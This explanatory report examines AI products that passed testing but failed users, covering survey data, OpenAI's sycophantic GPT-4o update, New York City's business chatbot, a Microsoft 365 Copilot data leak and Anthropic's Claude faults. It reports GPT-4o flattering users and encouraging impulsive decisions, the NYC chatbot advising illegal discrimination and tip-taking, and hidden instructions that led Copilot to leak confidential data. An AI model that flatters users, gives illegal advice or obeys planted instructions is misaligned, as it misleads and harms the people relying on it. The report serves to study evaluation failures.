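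## Failures that reached users after testing

Many companies have released AI systems that passed their tests but then failed when customers used them. In a few cases, enough is publicly known about the testing to explain why it did not prevent the failure.

### How many companies report such failures

In June 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. It asked whether, in the past year, their organisation had released an AI agent or feature that passed its internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. *The agent evaluation gap* reports that 50% said yes, and a quarter of all respondents said it had happened more than once. Another 36% said no, 8% said their organisation ran no tests before release, and 6% said it did not track the causes of failures closely enough to know.

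VentureBeat asked again in August, with 140 respondents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives a figure of 61%, but only for organisations that test before release. Calculated the same way, the June figure would be about 54%, and with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

The respondents chose to take part, and people who have had a bad failure may be more eager to answer questions about reliability. VentureBeat also counted any incorrect output as a failure, and it reported the share of companies affected rather than the share of releases. If every company released 20 AI features a year and each had a 3.4% chance of failing after it passed testing, about half of the companies would have at least one such failure to report, even though almost 97% of the features that passed worked well.

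However, some companies that answered no may have had failures they didn't notice. In the June survey, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were running, and 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right.

Sinch, which sells software for communicating with customers, surveyed a much larger group of more than 2,500 senior decision-makers in ten countries. CX Dive reports that about three-quarters of the organisations had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after release. Nearly a third cited exposure of customer data as the leading cause, and 22% cited invented facts or a risk to the brand. Sinch did not ask whether the agents had passed a test, so its figure does not confirm VentureBeat's.

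The withdrawal rate was higher still, at 81%, among organisations with mature controls. TechRadar reports Sinch's explanation that good controls help companies notice problems. That is plausible, though these organisations may also have released more agents. Sinch also found that 90% of decision-makers were confident in their readiness for AI, and that withdrawal rates were about the same however ready an organisation felt.

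### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, along with safety tests. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

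None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding the problem. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just started using the same kind of ratings to train the model, so the model was likely to do well on the test even if it was sycophantic.

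Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The testers' warning probably looks clearer in hindsight. Some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during the hands-on tests. OpenAI also does not report how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease was weak evidence of a problem with this one.

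OpenAI finished the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal data had made the problem obvious, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It had used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress, but it now promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B test results look good.

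### New York City's business chatbot

In September 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to answer business owners' questions. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) announced the pilot in October and a plan to develop a framework for evaluating AI tools, so the city released the chatbot before it had the framework.

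In March 2024, about six months after launch, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, who had no special access, asked the chatbot questions that a landlord or a restaurant owner might well ask. As VICE recounts, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and told employers that they could take their workers' tips, both of which are illegal.

City officials knew that a chatbot could give wrong answers, and the page already carried a warning about incorrect or harmful content. The Markup (2024) describes a recorded panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up Air Canada, which was sued after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said. A co-founder of Nuvalence, a contractor on the project, recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" and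 that they worked through concerns, but not "as a means to slow things down".

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that Mayor Eric Adams told his staff to fix the problems but left the chatbot online. THE CITY (2024) found that the page had gained a more prominent warning telling users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice. The warning was honest, but a shop owner who has to check every answer against the official website gains little from the chatbot.

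The city expanded the chatbot in March 2025 to cover general government services. That December, the New York City Comptroller published an audit of the wider project, *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). According to the audit, the technology office supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary was too brief for the auditors to tell whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

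The auditors found faults in the chatbot by asking simple questions. It refused a question about business rubbish collection, then answered it in detail when they asked again. It helped with summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors noted that such faults may particularly affect people who speak English as a second language.

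The technology office claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate. The auditors recalculated its figures for August 2025 using every question asked, including those the office had left out, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%.

The auditors and the technology office also disagreed about users' ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the technology office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. The technology office's figure assumes that everyone who left no rating was satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only about 3% of the questions, and the people who left ratings were probably those with the strongest feelings. Experts could have settled the disagreement by grading a few hundred randomly chosen answers.

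The Comptroller recommended red teaming. The technology office disagreed with the recommendation and said it already did this.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor on January 1, 2026, decided to end the chatbot to save money. The Markup (2026) reports that he put its cost at around half a million dollars. As of January 30, 22 months after the reporters published their findings, the city had not set a date for removing it.

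### A data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security warned Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can use a company's emails and files. An attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential information by hiding instructions in content it would read, without the victim clicking on anything. According to Fortune (2025), the attack got around protections meant to limit users to their own files.

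The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. The first fix may have been too narrow. Aim Security, which kept the flaw secret until it was fully repaired, says the repair took five months. Microsoft says no customers were affected and that it has added further defences.

Hidden instructions were a known risk, and Microsoft's red team had already written that the most effective attacks combine several weaknesses. Copilot has to read text from outside the company and search private files to be useful. These abilities can each pass separate tests and still be dangerous in combination. It is unclear whether Microsoft's testers had tried a similar attack and failed or had never tried one.

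### Anthropic's server faults

Anthropic's Claude models run on three kinds of chip, and customers can use them directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains them:

- **Wrong servers:** From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic divided traffic between servers made it much more common, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
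- **Stray characters:** From August 25, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.
- **Missing words:** In late August, engineers rewrote the code that picks each piece of an answer. They removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the fault behind it. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which sometimes excluded the most likely next piece of text.

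Before a full release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests on a new version, has engineers try it, and releases it to a small group. These checks did not detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on an average score. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and their chance of a correct answer fell from 90% to 70%, the overall share of correct answers would fall by only 0.16 percentage points.

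Some users were much worse off than that average, because once one of their requests went to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. It opened an investigation in late August and made most of the repairs between September 2 and 16. Customers on Amazon's platform were still waiting for the complete server fix when Anthropic published its account. Anthropic then developed more sensitive tests, added a check for unexpected characters and said it would test its live systems continuously.

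A customer working alone would have had little chance of finding the server fault, which affected at most 0.18% of requests to Sonnet 4 on Amazon's platform. If the illustrative bank had used that model there, its nightly test of 500 questions would have included no more than one affected request on average.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again noticed problems before Anthropic did, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

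On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, less reasoning had led to slightly worse results but much shorter waits, which Anthropic thought was a good trade. Users said they preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic made a change meant to discard Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep discarding reasoning at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only after a long break, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to see. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different versions from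 customers. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. With access to all the related code, the reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep Claude's messages short, after several weeks of tests showed no loss of quality. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

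A small drop takes many tests to detect. If the drop was from 80% to 77% of tasks completed correctly, the formula used earlier for live monitoring gives about 2,900 independent tasks for each version. Running the same tasks on both versions and comparing the results task by task would usually take fewer. But the number of tests was probably not the main problem, since even a huge test set will show no drop if it lacks the kind of task on which the new version does worse.

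One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. A company that keeps its own logs can run a similar analysis when it suspects that a supplier's product has got worse.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version. Tests written after a failure are best at catching the same failure, and the improvements Anthropic made to its tests after the 2025 server faults did not prevent the new problems.

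### Why the tests did not prevent these failures

The failures had several causes, and some had more than one:

| Cause | Examples | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had listed the risk | Probably the stray characters in Claude's answers | People exploring the product without a list |
| The company knew of the risk but did not measure it well | ChatGPT's flattery, Claude Code's shorter messages, and probably New York's illegal advice | A test set aimed at that risk |
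| Someone overruled a warning | ChatGPT's flattery, Claude Code's reduced reasoning | Clear rules for stopping a release |
| The fault arose between components | Copilot's data leak, Claude Code's lost reasoning | Tests of the whole product in realistic conditions |
| Something changed after the test | Anthropic's change to its server traffic | Repeated tests on the live system |

More testing would most clearly have helped where an organization knew of a risk but did not measure it well. OpenAI could have written a test for sycophancy, and New York could have asked a lawyer to write 200 questions about tips, rent and wages. Both needed different kinds of test questions more than a larger number of the same kind.

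Faults between components are harder to test for because there are so many combinations. An application with ten features has 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three. The illustrative bank cannot test them all, but it can start with the dangerous ones, such as those that handle both text from strangers and private data. It can also test the way customers use the application, for example by leaving a conversation overnight and continuing it the next day.

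Retesting after a known change is cheap, but nobody may think to rerun quality tests after a routine adjustment to server traffic.

More testing does little good if the people in charge ignore the results. Starting in March 2024, New York officials had clear evidence that their chatbot gave advice that would be illegal to follow, but they kept it online. The decision about Claude Code's reasoning was more defensible because tests had shown only a slight loss of quality and a real benefit.

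Some companies are responding by keeping a person in the release decision. Plumb reports on VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, so some of this shift may come from who answered. Human approval also does not guarantee that failures will be caught, since people at OpenAI decided to release the GPT-4o update.

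### The failures that testing prevented

These cases cannot show that testing fails in general, because companies seldom publish the failures they catch. Suppose two companies each build a product with 100 serious failures, and one finds 95 before release while the other finds 50. If the public hears about five failures from each, the two companies look equally careless.

The public record also over-represents companies that explain their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the main accounts of their own failures and chose what to include, but a company that published nothing would not appear here at all. These cases therefore do not show that the two companies test less well than competitors that disclose less.

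In some documented cases, testing led to a change in the product. Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1 got a stricter filter, and Unique changed its investment assistant. Testing also led Anthropic to remove the instruction about short messages, although the broader tests came four days after the release.

Clear public examples of a test that stopped a release altogether are much harder to find. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) discusses indirect evidence from a survey of more than 300 teams with agents in use. Their main difficulty was reliability, including how to evaluate whether an agent was correct. Many responded by building simpler agents, and 68% of the agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in.

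The same article cites a McKinsey survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents had agents beyond the pilot stage. Some projects may have stopped because a test revealed a serious failure, and others because they were too expensive or not useful. The two figures suggest that doubts about reliability hold back many agents, but they don't separate these reasons, so it is unclear how often a failed test was responsible.
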